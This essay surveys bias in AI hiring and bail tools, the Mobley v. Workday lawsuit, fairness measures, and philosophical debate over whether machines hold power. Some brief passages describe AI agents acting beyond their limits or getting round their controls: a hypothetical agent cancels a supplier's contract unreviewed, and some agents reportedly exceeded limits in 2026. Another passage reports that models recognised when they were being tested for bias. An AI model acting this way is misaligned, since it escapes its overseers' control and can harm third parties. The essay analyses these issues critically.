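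Models may also recognise that they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed their models four copies of an application that differed only in a name signalling race, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They may still have ranked the copies equal because the applications were equally good, rather than to hide a preference, since they also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The researchers therefore took their ranking results only from sets that mixed applications of different quality.

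Small details of an audit can matter as much as race. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 of a place in the rankings, which is at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study. Changing the wording of the instructions at first seemed to cut the ratings of candidates with Black-sounding names by 0.32 of a point, but the two groups had received different applications. The effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared matching applications.

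The same percentage-point gap makes a larger relative difference when fewer people are selected. In an experiment with real employers in Boston and Chicago, a gap of about three percentage points meant that applications with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, because employers called so few applicants back. Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and at that rate a two-point gap means only about 4% more invitations.

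All of these audits measure outputs for fictional people. They show that language models are not always biased in the same direction, so an employer cannot infer from them how its own product behaves. Equal pass rates across groups also do not mean that a product picks good workers. Narayanan points out that vendors advertise the bias audits they have passed, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when somebody digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

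### *Mobley v. Workday*

Evidence about real applicants may come from a lawsuit in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, he claimed that its system had rejected him 80 to 100 times when he applied to companies that used it. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. The rest of the case relies mainly on *disparate impact*, the legal idea that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group, regardless of intent.

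In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed people to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, she let most of the newer claims go ahead. One alleges that the software filters people by signs such as gaps in their employment history, which could count against people who have been ill or disabled.

The applicants asked in September 2026 to represent much larger classes of people, divided by race, sex, age and disability. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, describe the statistics in that request. Rejections of Black applicants were allegedly more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and rejections of women more than 15. These figures measure how unlikely the gaps are to be due to chance, not how large they are, and the podcast gives no percentages. If about half of all applicants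 pass, 18 standard deviations would mean a gap of about 13 percentage points with 10,000 applicants in each group, but only about 1.3 points with a million in each.

Workday denies the claims, and on 10 November 2026 it asked the judge to refuse the larger classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday argues that employers switch the features on, configure them and make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI scored them. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the gaps.

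Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at 112 employers that used one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that did not. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people join such a lawsuit after being rejected, and their accounts are little help in judging how often other people succeeded. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

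### Do people pass the bias on?

Workday's defence that recruiters make the decisions matters less if recruiters mostly do what the software suggests. Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by asking 528 people to choose between equally good candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. However, the participants were volunteers with no job to fill, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might be more careful.

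In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) tested whether people absorb a system's bias, rather than just follow its biased suggestions. Participants saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more happy or more sad overall. The first participants chose "sad" about 53% of the time, although the groups were balanced. A model trained on their answers exaggerated this small lean, much as the program in the painting example did, and chose "sad" about 65% of the time.

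New participants then gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change their minds. Over the session, their first answers, given before they saw the model's, went from about 50% "sad" to about 56%, so they had learned the bias and were not just deferring to the model. People who saw another person's answers instead showed no comparable shift. An accurate model made people more accurate.

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked people which of several faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. Participants chose White men about 32% of the time before seeing an image generator's pictures of financial managers, most of which showed White men, and about 38% of the time afterwards. The researchers measured this change soon after exposure, and it is unknown whether it lasts for months or affects whom people hire.

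Advice from AI can also counteract a bias that people already have. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. They gave 50 people 70 disputes each and asked whom they supported. Half the participants also saw a suggestion that they believed came from AI. The researchers changed one detail of a dispute at a time, such as by adding a threat or an offer of compensation, and checked whether participants' opinions changed.

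Without suggestions, five kinds of detail pushed participants towards the merchant, usually the more powerful party: appeals to rules, threats, compensation, technical language and extra length. In several cases, it hardly mattered which party had used them. Participants saw a merchant's threat as official but a customer's as an emotional outburst, so threats from either party helped the merchant.

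The suggestions weakened four of these five biases. When a dispute contained a threat, for example, support for the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher among people who saw suggestions. But the suggestions strengthened the effect of appeals to rules: support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher than without suggestions. They also introduced a bias towards merchants when one side included a link to an outside source, although the link was empty. One participant assumed that the AI had checked it.

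The study did not test an AI system's bias, because it used no AI system. Li and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves, based on the reasons that the platform's human reviewers had given. No one saw the same suggestions labelled as human, so the improvement may come from good advice and have little to do with the label. The two harmful effects also need checking, because the paper prints the same test statistic for both of them and for an unrelated result, with effect sizes that do not match. This is probably a misprint.

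### Compared with people deciding alone

A biased algorithm may still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. In the economists' experiment with 83,000 invented applications, large American firms favoured White names by 1.6 percentage points. Several of the models that Gao and colleagues tested came closer to equal treatment, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or sex. Other models were biased in the opposite direction.

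The best-known favourable result comes from a study of bail, described by Narayanan, in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with those of a simulated algorithm that jailed the defendants it rated most risky. Crime fell by up to 24.7% in one simulation with the same number of people in jail, and the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% in another with no more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that these gains could come with smaller racial disparities than under the judges.

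This was a simulation, and real judges can disregard a risk score. After Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this happened because judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient when they used the scores, while judges in racially mixed urban areas changed less, and not because the score was more biased. So an algorithm that would narrow a gap on its own may widen it when people decide where and when to follow it.

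Gao and colleagues cite research on credit markets in which machine learning improved predictions of who would repay but increased disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more from the improvement than others.

One clear advantage of algorithms is that their bias is easier to measure. A researcher can run the same résumé through a model under 40 names in an afternoon, but it is harder to test thousands of managers who each make a few decisions and rarely record their reasons. Narayanan, who generally criticizes the focus on bias, accepts that companies and governments have usually been willing to fix a plainly discriminatory algorithm once journalists or lawyers put pressure on them. Amazon, for example, scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener.

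### What happened to people afterwards

The applicants in the hiring audits are invented, so the audits cannot show whether rejected applicants find other work. The experiments on human judgement lasted days at most. The harm in the Dutch case is real and long-lasting, but there is no comparison with similar parents who faced the same rules without the model. None of this research follows people affected by a biased system for several years and compares their income, standing or influence with that of people who were not affected.

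The audits don't show whether the harm grows or fades, because they would report the same gap either way. Suppose five older applicants miss out on an interview because of a biased ranking. If they all find equally good jobs within a month, the ranking has changed very little, but if they stay out of work for a long time, the rejections could lower their earnings for a decade.

Effects on people's influence are even harder to study. Someone who is turned down for a job may also lose the chance to choose the next recruits, join a professional body or give money to a campaign. None of the studies measured these effects.

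Better studies are possible. The hospital in Obermeyer's research had a fixed cut-off, so researchers could compare how patients just above and just below it, who would have been almost equally ill, were doing five years later. An employer could let a model rank applicants for a random half of its vacancies, and researchers could then follow everyone who applied through tax records. For this they would need the vendor's scores, the applicants' identities and permission to link the two.

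## When does a biased decision change who has power?

In 2020, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri proposed in *Nature* that people ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues take this to mean that ethical work on AI should improve the lives of the most marginalised people and move power towards them. They reviewed 526 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that most had commendable goals but dealt only superficially with harm to marginalised groups.

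Someone can ask Kalluri's question without sharing that aim. An employer and a trade union might both want to know how a hiring model shifts power, but disagree about which way it should shift. Power is also hard to measure, since the word has several meanings and there are far fewer formulas for it than for bias. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) still advises product managers to think about power instead of bias, partly because "bias" has so many mathematical definitions that engineers can find it unworkable.

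### What a fairness test checks

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe tried to supply some formulas in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). They begin with an organisation, such as an employer, that makes yes-or-no decisions about people. It tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[W(M − c)]

W is 1 if the employer hires an applicant and 0 if it doesn't. M is her "merit", meaning whatever the employer cares about, such as the value of the work she would do. c is the cost of hiring her, mainly her wage, and E is the average over all applicants. If c is $50,000, hiring someone whose work is worth $70,000 adds $20,000 to profit, while hiring someone whose work is worth $40,000 loses $10,000. The employer can't see M in advance, so it predicts M from the application and hires everyone whose predicted merit is above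 c.

One common fairness test, *predictive parity*, compares the people the employer hires from each group. The employer passes if their average merit is the same:

E[M | W = 1, A = 1] = E[M | W = 1, A = 0]

The variable A records which group a person belongs to. Suppose 200 of 500 younger applicants can do a job, but only 50 of 500 older ones can, and merit, M, is 1 for those who can and 0 for those who can't. An employer that predicts perfectly and wants only profit hires those 250 people. Everyone it hires has a merit of 1, so the average is 1 in both groups and the employer passes the test. Younger applicants are still four times as likely to get a job. The result would be the same if the older applicants lacked the skills because the employer had never trained them.

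This proof works only if people either have merit or don't. If merit comes in degrees, even a perfectly informed employer can fail the test, because one group may contain more outstanding people than the other. Kasy and Abebe's main point doesn't depend on the exact test. An employer fails such tests when it is prejudiced, when its records mismeasure merit, or when it predicts badly. In each case, its decisions are judged against its own goal.

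### Three objections

Kasy and Abebe object to treating an unequal result as fair whenever differences in merit explain it. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) imagines a company that promotes the people it expects to add most to profit. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that Lakisha is more likely to have children and Jamal to look after elderly relatives. An economist then testifies that there was no discrimination, since the algorithm was maximising profit as intended.

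Better prediction can improve fairness on this measure while making people less equal. Suppose an employer has 500 younger and 500 older applicants, and 80% of the younger ones and 60% of the older ones can do the job. The employer can't tell which applicants are able, but still finds it worthwhile to hire all 1,000. It fails the test because its younger recruits are better on average. With a perfect model, it could hire only the 700 who can do the work, and it would pass. Of the 300 people no longer hired, 200 are older. Many people would think the employer is entitled to turn them down, but the test doesn't measure whether the groups have become more equal.

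The tests also cover only what happens inside the algorithm. Suppose there are 400 people, 200 from a richer group who start with one unit of income each and 200 from a poorer group who start with none. A job adds one unit, and half of each group is qualified for it. With a subsidy for hiring people from the poorer group, the employer hires all of them and the qualified people from the richer group, so 300 people end up with one unit and 100 with two. If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only qualified people and passes the test, but 100 people end up with nothing.

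Finally, a comparison of group averages ignores inequality within groups. In another of Kasy and Abebe's examples, an employer could equalise the average merit of its recruits across two groups by rejecting the weaker half of one group, whom it would otherwise have hired. The employer then counts as fairer under this test, but nobody in the other group gains, and the people it rejects fall further behind the rest of their own group.

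### Whose interests count?

Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose what an algorithm maximises. One clue is whose interests its decisions serve. Economists often give each person's gains a weight and work out which decisions produce the largest weighted total. Someone who especially wants to help poor people, for example, gives their gains more weight. Kasy and Abebe work backwards from the decisions to find the weights that would make those decisions the best ones, which are called *inverse welfare weights*.

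Suppose an employer has one vacancy and two applicants. The job would raise Anna's income by $20,000, because she already has a decent job, and Ben's by $40,000, because he is out of work. The employer picks Anna. If the aim were to maximise weighted gains, this would be the right choice only if

Anna's weight × 20,000 ≥ Ben's weight × 40,000

So Anna's weight must be at least twice Ben's. Kasy and Abebe's general formula also includes the cost of each hire. A person's weight must be above that cost divided by their gain if the employer hires them, and below it if the employer rejects them. If each hire costs $30,000, Anna's weight must be above 1.5 and Ben's below 0.75, so hers is again more than twice his.

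Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, applied a similar method to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme in Mexico. Indigenous households were more likely than others to receive the benefit, but they also gained much more from it. Given the size of those gains, the programme's ranking of households was consistent with giving Indigenous households' interests 11.7% less weight, although a count of recipients would have suggested that it favoured them.

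That figure depends on what counts as a gain. Björkegren and colleagues included consumption, children's health and school attendance, and their method gives no value to anything else. They also needed experimental data on how the programme affected different kinds of household, including those it would normally exclude. Few employers would assign jobs at random to learn how much each applicant gains, so the weights behind a hiring model would be much harder to estimate.

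Kasy and Abebe call these weights one measure of people's "effective social power". The weights show whose interests the decisions favour, which isn't quite the same as power. The employer may have picked Anna because she was better at the job, without considering either applicant's income, and Anna may have had no influence over the decision. A boss's nephew could have a very large weight and still depend entirely on his uncle's goodwill, which on Pettit's account would leave him dominated. The employer, who made the choice, isn't among the people whose weights the formula compares.

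Developers choose how much weight each case gets, even if they never think about it. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that maximising a plain average, such as a model's accuracy, is already a choice about how to distribute value, because it gives every case the same weight. Narayanan argues that algorithms for allocating donated organs have put saving the most lives, or years of life, ahead of other considerations, such as whether some patients deserve an organ more. This was a large change in medical ethics, and it seems to have happened with little public debate. Whoever wrote the goal into the system gained influence over who lives, whether or not the system is biased against any group.

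### COMPAS without the racial disparity

Much of the argument over fairness measures began with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) recounts the dispute. In 2016, ProPublica journalists studied the program's use in Broward County, Florida. They found that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant a similar chance of reoffending for both groups.

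Both claims can be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that in each of two 1,000-person groups, 60% of people labeled high-risk reoffend and 20% of people labeled low-risk do. The labels then mean the same thing in both groups. The program labels 500 people high-risk in the first group, where 400 people reoffend in total, and 200 in the second, where 280 do. Among people who don't reoffend, it wrongly labels 200 of 600 as high-risk in the first group (33%), but only 80 of 720 in the second (11%). Unless a program predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, it can't satisfy both ideas of fairness.

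Kasy and Abebe used the COMPAS data to compare the existing scores with two hypothetical alternatives. One lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every White defendant's by the same amount. The other predicted perfectly who would reoffend. The last column gives the width of the range that contains the middle half of jail times.

| Scores | High scorers who reoffended (Black, White) | Average days in jail (Black, White) | Spread of jail times |
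|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49.1, 36.9 | 23.8 days |
| Existing | 64%, 60% | 53.0, 29.5 | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 65.9, 42.9 | 59.9 days |

The existing scores come closer to predictive parity than the adjusted ones, but the gap in average jail time between Black and White defendants is 23.5 days under the existing scores and 12.2 under the adjusted ones. Perfect prediction fully satisfies predictive parity but still leaves a gap of 23.0 days. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the groups rises at each step, but their figures don't support this for the last step. The spread of jail times among all defendants does rise sharply.

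All the jail times are estimates, based on the assumption that defendants with the same recorded characteristics, such as age and previous offences, received different scores more or less at random. Abebe and Kasy (2021) call this assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration" in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, a set of slides on the same work. The table shows that fairness and equality do not always go together, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a real court.

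Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if the racial disparity vanished. He doesn't insist on an answer, but he thinks the focus on disparities has drawn attention away from the question. Holding people in jail because of a prediction means confining them for something they might do, which critics say fails to respect them as responsible agents. A defendant may also find a risk score hard to understand or challenge. These complaints apply to defendants of every race.

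He also cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is a grave harm, so detention would make sense only for people at extremely high risk of committing a serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson say no existing tool is good enough to identify those people.

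Equalising the errors would change which defendants a court detains, and so the balance between racial groups. But the court would still have the same power over each defendant, and the company that sells the program would still have the same influence over many courts.

Narayanan makes a similar point about hiring. Employers use automated games and one-way video interviews mainly to fill jobs such as shop and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build these tools. An audit of one employer's system would miss this difference, because it compares only the people that system assessed.

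### Replies from the other side

Northpointe argued that an unbiased rule naturally produces unequal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates. Green answers that past and present discrimination helped create those different rates, so a perfectly accurate score would still send more Black defendants to jail. He may be right, but a judge without a score would face the same unequal conditions. Northpointe's argument is a better defence of the program than of jailing people because of their predicted risk.

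Other defenders say that algorithms make people state trade-offs that judges and managers usually leave unspoken. Narayanan himself accepts that fairness measures are useful warning signs, as long as nobody treats them as rules a system must satisfy. Kasy also says that bias is worth studying even if equality of welfare is the real goal, because bias is one cause of inequality and may be a good place to intervene.

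A fairness rule can make an employer give up some profit when prediction is imperfect, as it is in practice, so it is also an exaggeration to say that fairness measures only serve employers' interests. Kasy argues that the conflicts between fairness and profit disappear when profits are maximised, but he and Abebe acknowledge that the two can conflict when prediction is imperfect.

Other critics would replace fairness rules with direct concern for people's welfare. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, use the example of diabetes screening, which they assume is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. In American survey data, a model that ignored race would miss nearly 14% of Asian patients even though they would benefit from screening. It would also screen about 9% of White patients who would be better off without the test. Screening an equal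 share of each group would leave people in both groups worse off, because White patients would be tested at a risk of only 1%, and Asian patients not until their risk reached about 2.5%.

This argument is strong when the decision-maker and the person want the same thing. A patient benefits from an accurate prediction of her risk, but a defendant doesn't benefit from an accurate prediction that he will reoffend, nor does a rejected applicant benefit from an employer's accurate estimate of her productivity. In the last two cases, a better prediction serves the organisation first, and how it affects the person is a separate question.

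Even when everyone agrees to maximise welfare, somebody has to decide whose welfare matters most. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss their hearings and face arrest. Black residents live further away on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximise appearances produces 730 extra ones, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half the rides lowers the total to 710. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that neither choice is correct. The choice depends on how people value 20 appearances against a more even distribution of rides, which leaves open who should make it.

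One way to judge whether a rule is fair is to imagine choosing it before knowing which group you will belong to. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, conclude that this approach is "fundamentally different" from the usual statistical definitions of fairness. A system that satisfies a statistical definition may therefore not be one that people would choose without knowing their group.

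Balch (2024) argues in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* that improving algorithms can't solve the problem while a few large technology companies own the most powerful hardware, hire the best researchers and shape the standards for responsible development. This is a reasonable point about who sets the goals, but the changes in the COMPAS table suggest that a less biased system can still make a difference to the people it judges.

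### From bias to power

None of these writers gives a test for when a biased decision changes who has power, but their arguments suggest four conditions: the bias persists, it recurs across decisions, it affects resources that bring influence, and the people it harms can't contest it. No study has tested this inference.

Losing five places on a single shortlist may do older applicants little harm. But if the bias continues for years, fewer older people reach positions where they could influence how the employer hires. The bias also matters more if other employers share it, since a rejected applicant then has less chance of being hired elsewhere.

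A bias can also recur across different kinds of decisions. Green cites research showing that people held in jail before trial are more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later. A risk score can therefore affect a verdict, which can then affect a job application, even if the employer has never heard of the score.

Whether a biased decision changes who has power also depends on the resource at stake. A film service could recommend worse films to one group for decades without reducing anyone's influence. Biased decisions about income, education or liberty can reduce it, because people use these resources to bargain with employers, move to another city, hire a lawyer or take part in politics. Green's preferred reforms would weaken the link between such resources and power. For example, if people had more routes to a comfortable life without a degree, a biased admissions system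 would do less damage, even with the same algorithm.

The four conditions needn't be equally strong. One long prison sentence can take away most of a person's influence without any further decision. Meeting all four also doesn't prove that power has *shifted*, since the recruiter may have been just as biased as the model and just as hard to challenge.

When nobody can challenge a decision, the organisation gains power over everyone it judges, including the people it currently favours. The other conditions, persistence, recurrence and valuable resources, help one group gain power relative to another. Narayanan considers the lack of explanations and appeals a root cause of harm from automated decisions, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. He says organisations resist providing them because they require paid staff. He also describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when mistakes appear,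 point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. If the employer has trusted the software to decide, a rejected applicant may find nobody who accepts responsibility for the decision.

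## When a machine decides, who holds the power?

Suppose a woman loses her housing benefit and phones the office that paid it. An official tells her that the computer made the decision and he can't change it. The computer may have power over her, or it may be a tool that his own office bought, set up and could switch off. She has lost the money either way, but what would help her depends on which is true.

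### A test for machine power

Lazar offers a rough test. A system very likely has power over a person if

- it can substantially affect her,
- it could do otherwise, and
- it is not under the effective control of some other agent.

On this test, a program that only applies rules its owners wrote is a tool, and the power belongs to the people who put it in place. The case that the machine itself holds power is stronger if it learned its behaviour from data and works too fast, and on too large a scale, for its designers and deployers to control in practice.

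The test doesn't require the system to be conscious or to know right from wrong. A company can choose whether to ruin a supplier, though few people think the company itself feels anything. Moral agency matters for blame, which is a separate question. A guard dog that ignores its owner can keep people off a footpath without being a moral agent, and if it bites someone, the owner pays for the injury. Similarly, a machine could hold power while people keep all the responsibility for putting it in that position.

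It is less clear what "could do otherwise" means for a computer. A roulette wheel could have stopped at another number, and it can ruin a gambler, but nobody thinks the wheel has power over him. The condition makes most sense if it means that the system selects among options in response to the situation and no person fixed the selection in advance. But then it overlaps heavily with the condition about control, so most of the disagreement is about who controls the system.

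### The people behind the system

In *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), the philosopher Jonne Maas argues that the people who develop and deploy AI hold the power, because others depend on them. The woman needs the benefit, and whether she gets it depends on what the system does, which in turn depends on choices that the benefits office and its supplier made. So she depends indirectly on the office and the supplier, and this gives them power over her.

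Maas adopts Pettit's early view of domination, so she asks whether anything forces developers and deployers to track the interests of people like this woman. She thinks nothing reliably does at present, because AI systems are hard to understand, the public has little say in their design, and regulation is weak. The office might therefore dominate the woman even if it means well.

The abstract of *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2025) instead places the domination "between the AI and the person subjected to the AI", which sounds much closer to a machine holding power. But in the body of the paper, the relation is with AI systems "including their developers and deployers". In the longer version in her thesis, Maas says she speaks of technology as an agent only as shorthand, because a system's output can't be separated from the people who build it and interpret it.

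In a footnote, Maas counts an algorithmic system as an agent because, unlike a mountain, it changes state depending on whom it interacts with. This is a weak reason, since a vending machine does the same. The paper therefore gives little support to the idea that a machine can dominate people by itself.

She concludes that successful innovators dominate everyone in a digital society. She rejects the view that AI only worsens the existing oppression of disadvantaged groups, because ChatGPT has also disrupted the work of teachers and scriptwriters, whatever group they belong to. She traces this domination to an economic order that lets companies release new technology before there are laws to control it. Even people who haven't yet been affected by such a product are vulnerable to the next one.

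This explains why a teacher who never asked for ChatGPT might have a complaint against OpenAI, the company that released it. It fits the benefits office less well, because the woman's complaint would be just as serious if the office were using a decades-old program.

### A network instead of an agent

*The Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) argues that many AI systems include the people who use them. When someone clicks on a Google search result, the link leads to a Google server, which records the click and then forwards the person to the page. Google can also register whether the person soon returns to the results, a sign that the page disappointed them. It uses this information to improve its rankings, so users do part of the work of judging which pages are relevant.

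Facebook got similar help with recognising faces. Users had mostly avoided labelling photographs, so Facebook suggested names for them to choose from and made tagging friends part of socialising on the site. The labels helped to train DeepFace, the face-recognition system Facebook announced in 2014. Mühlhoff argues that the users of such a system help to make it work as well as being affected by it, and that most don't realise this.

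The book's closing chapter, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, objects to describing AI systems as autonomous agents at all, because this makes them sound like creatures that have joined human society and draws attention away from the companies that profit from them. It recommends thinking in terms of networks of people, machines and business interests instead.

Mühlhoff presents this as an ethical stance. He remarks that treating AI as humanlike is also a mistake, but he favours the network view for what it lets critics see, and explicitly not because it is truer. The view is therefore hard to use against Lazar's test, because whether a company can stop its system is a question of fact, and a description that helps critics of the industry could still be wrong about it.

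*Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?* takes almost the opposite position. The French philosopher Michel Foucault held that power is exercised only over free subjects, and that when people act on things, they are merely using their own capacities. The article argues that excluding machines from power relations is itself an exercise of power, and that generative AI shows a kind of resistance when its output goes beyond what people asked for. But a paragraph that nobody requested shows only that the user's control is incomplete, not that the program is opposing anyone.

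### Four cases

A benefits program might have one fixed rule: anyone who earns more than €1,500 a month gets nothing. If the woman earns €1,510, the program affects her a great deal, but legislators chose the limit and the office can change the code, so the program is a tool by Lazar's test. Maas's argument leads to the same conclusion, and also implies that the woman's position depends on whether she can contest the decision. Mühlhoff's view is less relevant here because claimants don't train the program. The official on the phone may be right that he can't restore her payment, but his employer could.

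A recommender is harder to classify. Suppose a video site makes a billion recommendations a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each one can check 960 in an eight-hour shift, so even 1,000 reviewers would see only about 0.1% of them. But the company can change what the system is set to maximize, such as viewing time, and this could alter all billion recommendations overnight. The company therefore has a lot of control over the general pattern but very little over what a particular teenager sees on a given evening.

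Lazar says that the designers of recommenders exercise power, even if they never meant to influence anyone's behaviour. Maas would also attribute power to the company, though it may not foresee what its system will do. She cites the suggestion that Facebook's recommendations helped to facilitate the genocide in Myanmar, which she says arguably nobody could have predicted when Facebook began. Mühlhoff's network view is at its most useful here, because users' clicks affect what other users see.

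Lazar calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that have power over their users. He cites research in which people's views changed when they wrote with the help of a politically opinionated language model. But his own test gives a more mixed result. When a chatbot refuses to draw a celebrity, it applies a policy the company chose, and Lazar himself says companies govern their users this way. When a woman asks whether to leave her husband, no employee has chosen the answer, so there is a stronger case that the chatbot itself holds power. Even then, the company can retrain or withdraw the model, and she can ignore the advice.

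Later in the same chapter, Lazar says more cautiously that if societies used language models to run large parts of life, the models *might* escape the control of their designers and deployers, and would then exercise power themselves. This is easier to defend than the claim about today's chatbots.

None of these writers discusses an AI agent that works by itself for days. Suppose a firm gives an agent five days to cut office costs, with access to the firm's email and a payment account. The agent takes 200 actions a day, and a manager reads the log at six every evening. At nine on Tuesday morning, the agent cancels a small printing company's contract. Nobody at the firm made that choice or will know about it until the manager reads the log nine hours later.

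The manager still has a good deal of control if she can restore the contract in the evening, but she has lost control over any layoffs the printer has already made. On Lazar's test, the case that the agent holds power is stronger the less she can check and undo its actions, or if it acts outside its limits, as some agents did in 2026. A defender of Maas could reply that the firm chose to read the log only once a day, which is a good reply as long as closer supervision would have worked.

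The table compares ordinary versions of the four systems.

| System | Who can direct it | Who can correct a decision | Who can stop it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule benefits program | Legislators and the benefits office | Officials, or a court on appeal | The benefits office | The government, through cheaper administration, and claimants who get paid sooner |
| Recommender | The company, and users slightly through their clicks | The company, but for very few of the choices | The company | The company, its advertisers and users who find what they like |
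| Chatbot | The developer, the deployer and, within limits, the user | The user can check or ignore an answer, and the developer can retrain the model | The developer or deployer | The developer, the deployer and users who get good answers |
| Agent working for days | The manager who sets the task, and the developer through training | The manager, if she notices in time and can undo the action | The manager or developer, unless the agent gets round their controls | The firm and the developer, sometimes at the expense of people the agent deals with |

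No machine appears in the last column. Lazar's test doesn't depend on who benefits, so a system could pass it without gaining anything, while its owner takes the profit. Mühlhoff's questions are mainly about who gains and who loses. Lazar and Mühlhoff could both be right about the same system, because the party that makes a choice may not be the one that profits from it.

### How much control is enough?

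Lazar doesn't say how much control counts as effective. In the office-costs example, the agent takes 1,000 actions over the five days. Suppose the manager must approve 20 of them in advance and can undo 900 of the rest in time. That leaves 80 actions, or 8%, beyond her control. This count means little without knowing how much harm each action could do, since 80 emails asking for price lists would hardly matter, but a single action that cancelled the printer's contract would matter a lot.

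People can also have control without using it. A company that could change its recommender, but leaves it alone because it makes money, has something like the standby control of Pettit's doorkeeper. It can't escape responsibility by saying it never interfered. But a doorkeeper has to see who is approaching. A company that can't tell what its system is doing has standby control over the system as a whole, but much less over any particular choice.

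Being able to switch a system off is a crude form of control. The benefits office could shut down its program, but then nobody would get paid. An official who can reverse one wrong decision may help the woman more than a director who can only shut down the whole program.

### Who is responsible?

In the housing case, legislators set the income limit, a supplier wrote the program, the office installed it, and the official typed in the woman's earnings. Each could truthfully say they did only a small part. If everyone's excuse is accepted, the woman has nobody to hold responsible. Workday's defence in the hiring lawsuit is similar.

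Mühlhoff thinks responsibility can't be divided according to what each party contributed when a system learns from millions of users. The users' shared habits make such a system possible, but no single user causes a measurable share of the harm, and one person who stops using it changes almost nothing. Instead of assigning blame, he proposes a forward-looking collective responsibility, under which people who share the habit should act together, through politics, to change how the industry works.

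This may well be a better guide to reforming Google than asking people to stop searching, but it doesn't give the woman an official who can restore her payment this month. That requires someone to be answerable for her case, even if many people contributed to the decision.

Describing the machine as powerful can make this harder, as the *Manifesto* warns. A firm whose agent ruins a small supplier would like to blame the agent. But Lazar's test doesn't excuse the firm, because holding power and being to blame are separate matters. A firm that releases a system it can't control has arguably behaved worse than one that controls its system.

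Calling the machine a mere tool can also protect its owners, because it suggests that they control it. Regulators who believe this may see no need for limits. They would learn more from testing that control than from either description. An inspector could ask the firm to halt its agent halfway through a task, reverse the agent's last ten actions and explain how the firm would have noticed a mistake.

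### What would help?

If developers and deployers hold the power, the people they affect need some power over them. Maas argues that explanations aren't enough, because a dictator can announce when and why he will interfere with his subjects and they still can't stop him. Consultation isn't enough either if the company decides whom to invite and whether to listen. She criticises the European Union's AI Act for asking companies to involve outsiders only where relevant. The Act also leaves many details to private standards bodies, which often rely on people from the industry the Act is meant to regulate.

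Maas's thesis proposes that the law require an independent person or body to take part in designing AI systems. This person or body would suggest which affected groups to include and check what the developers did with those groups' views. The developers would have to publish the comments they received and show how they used them, and the people consulted could object. Maas accepts that a law couldn't list the right groups in advance, because even two hospitals in one country may work differently.

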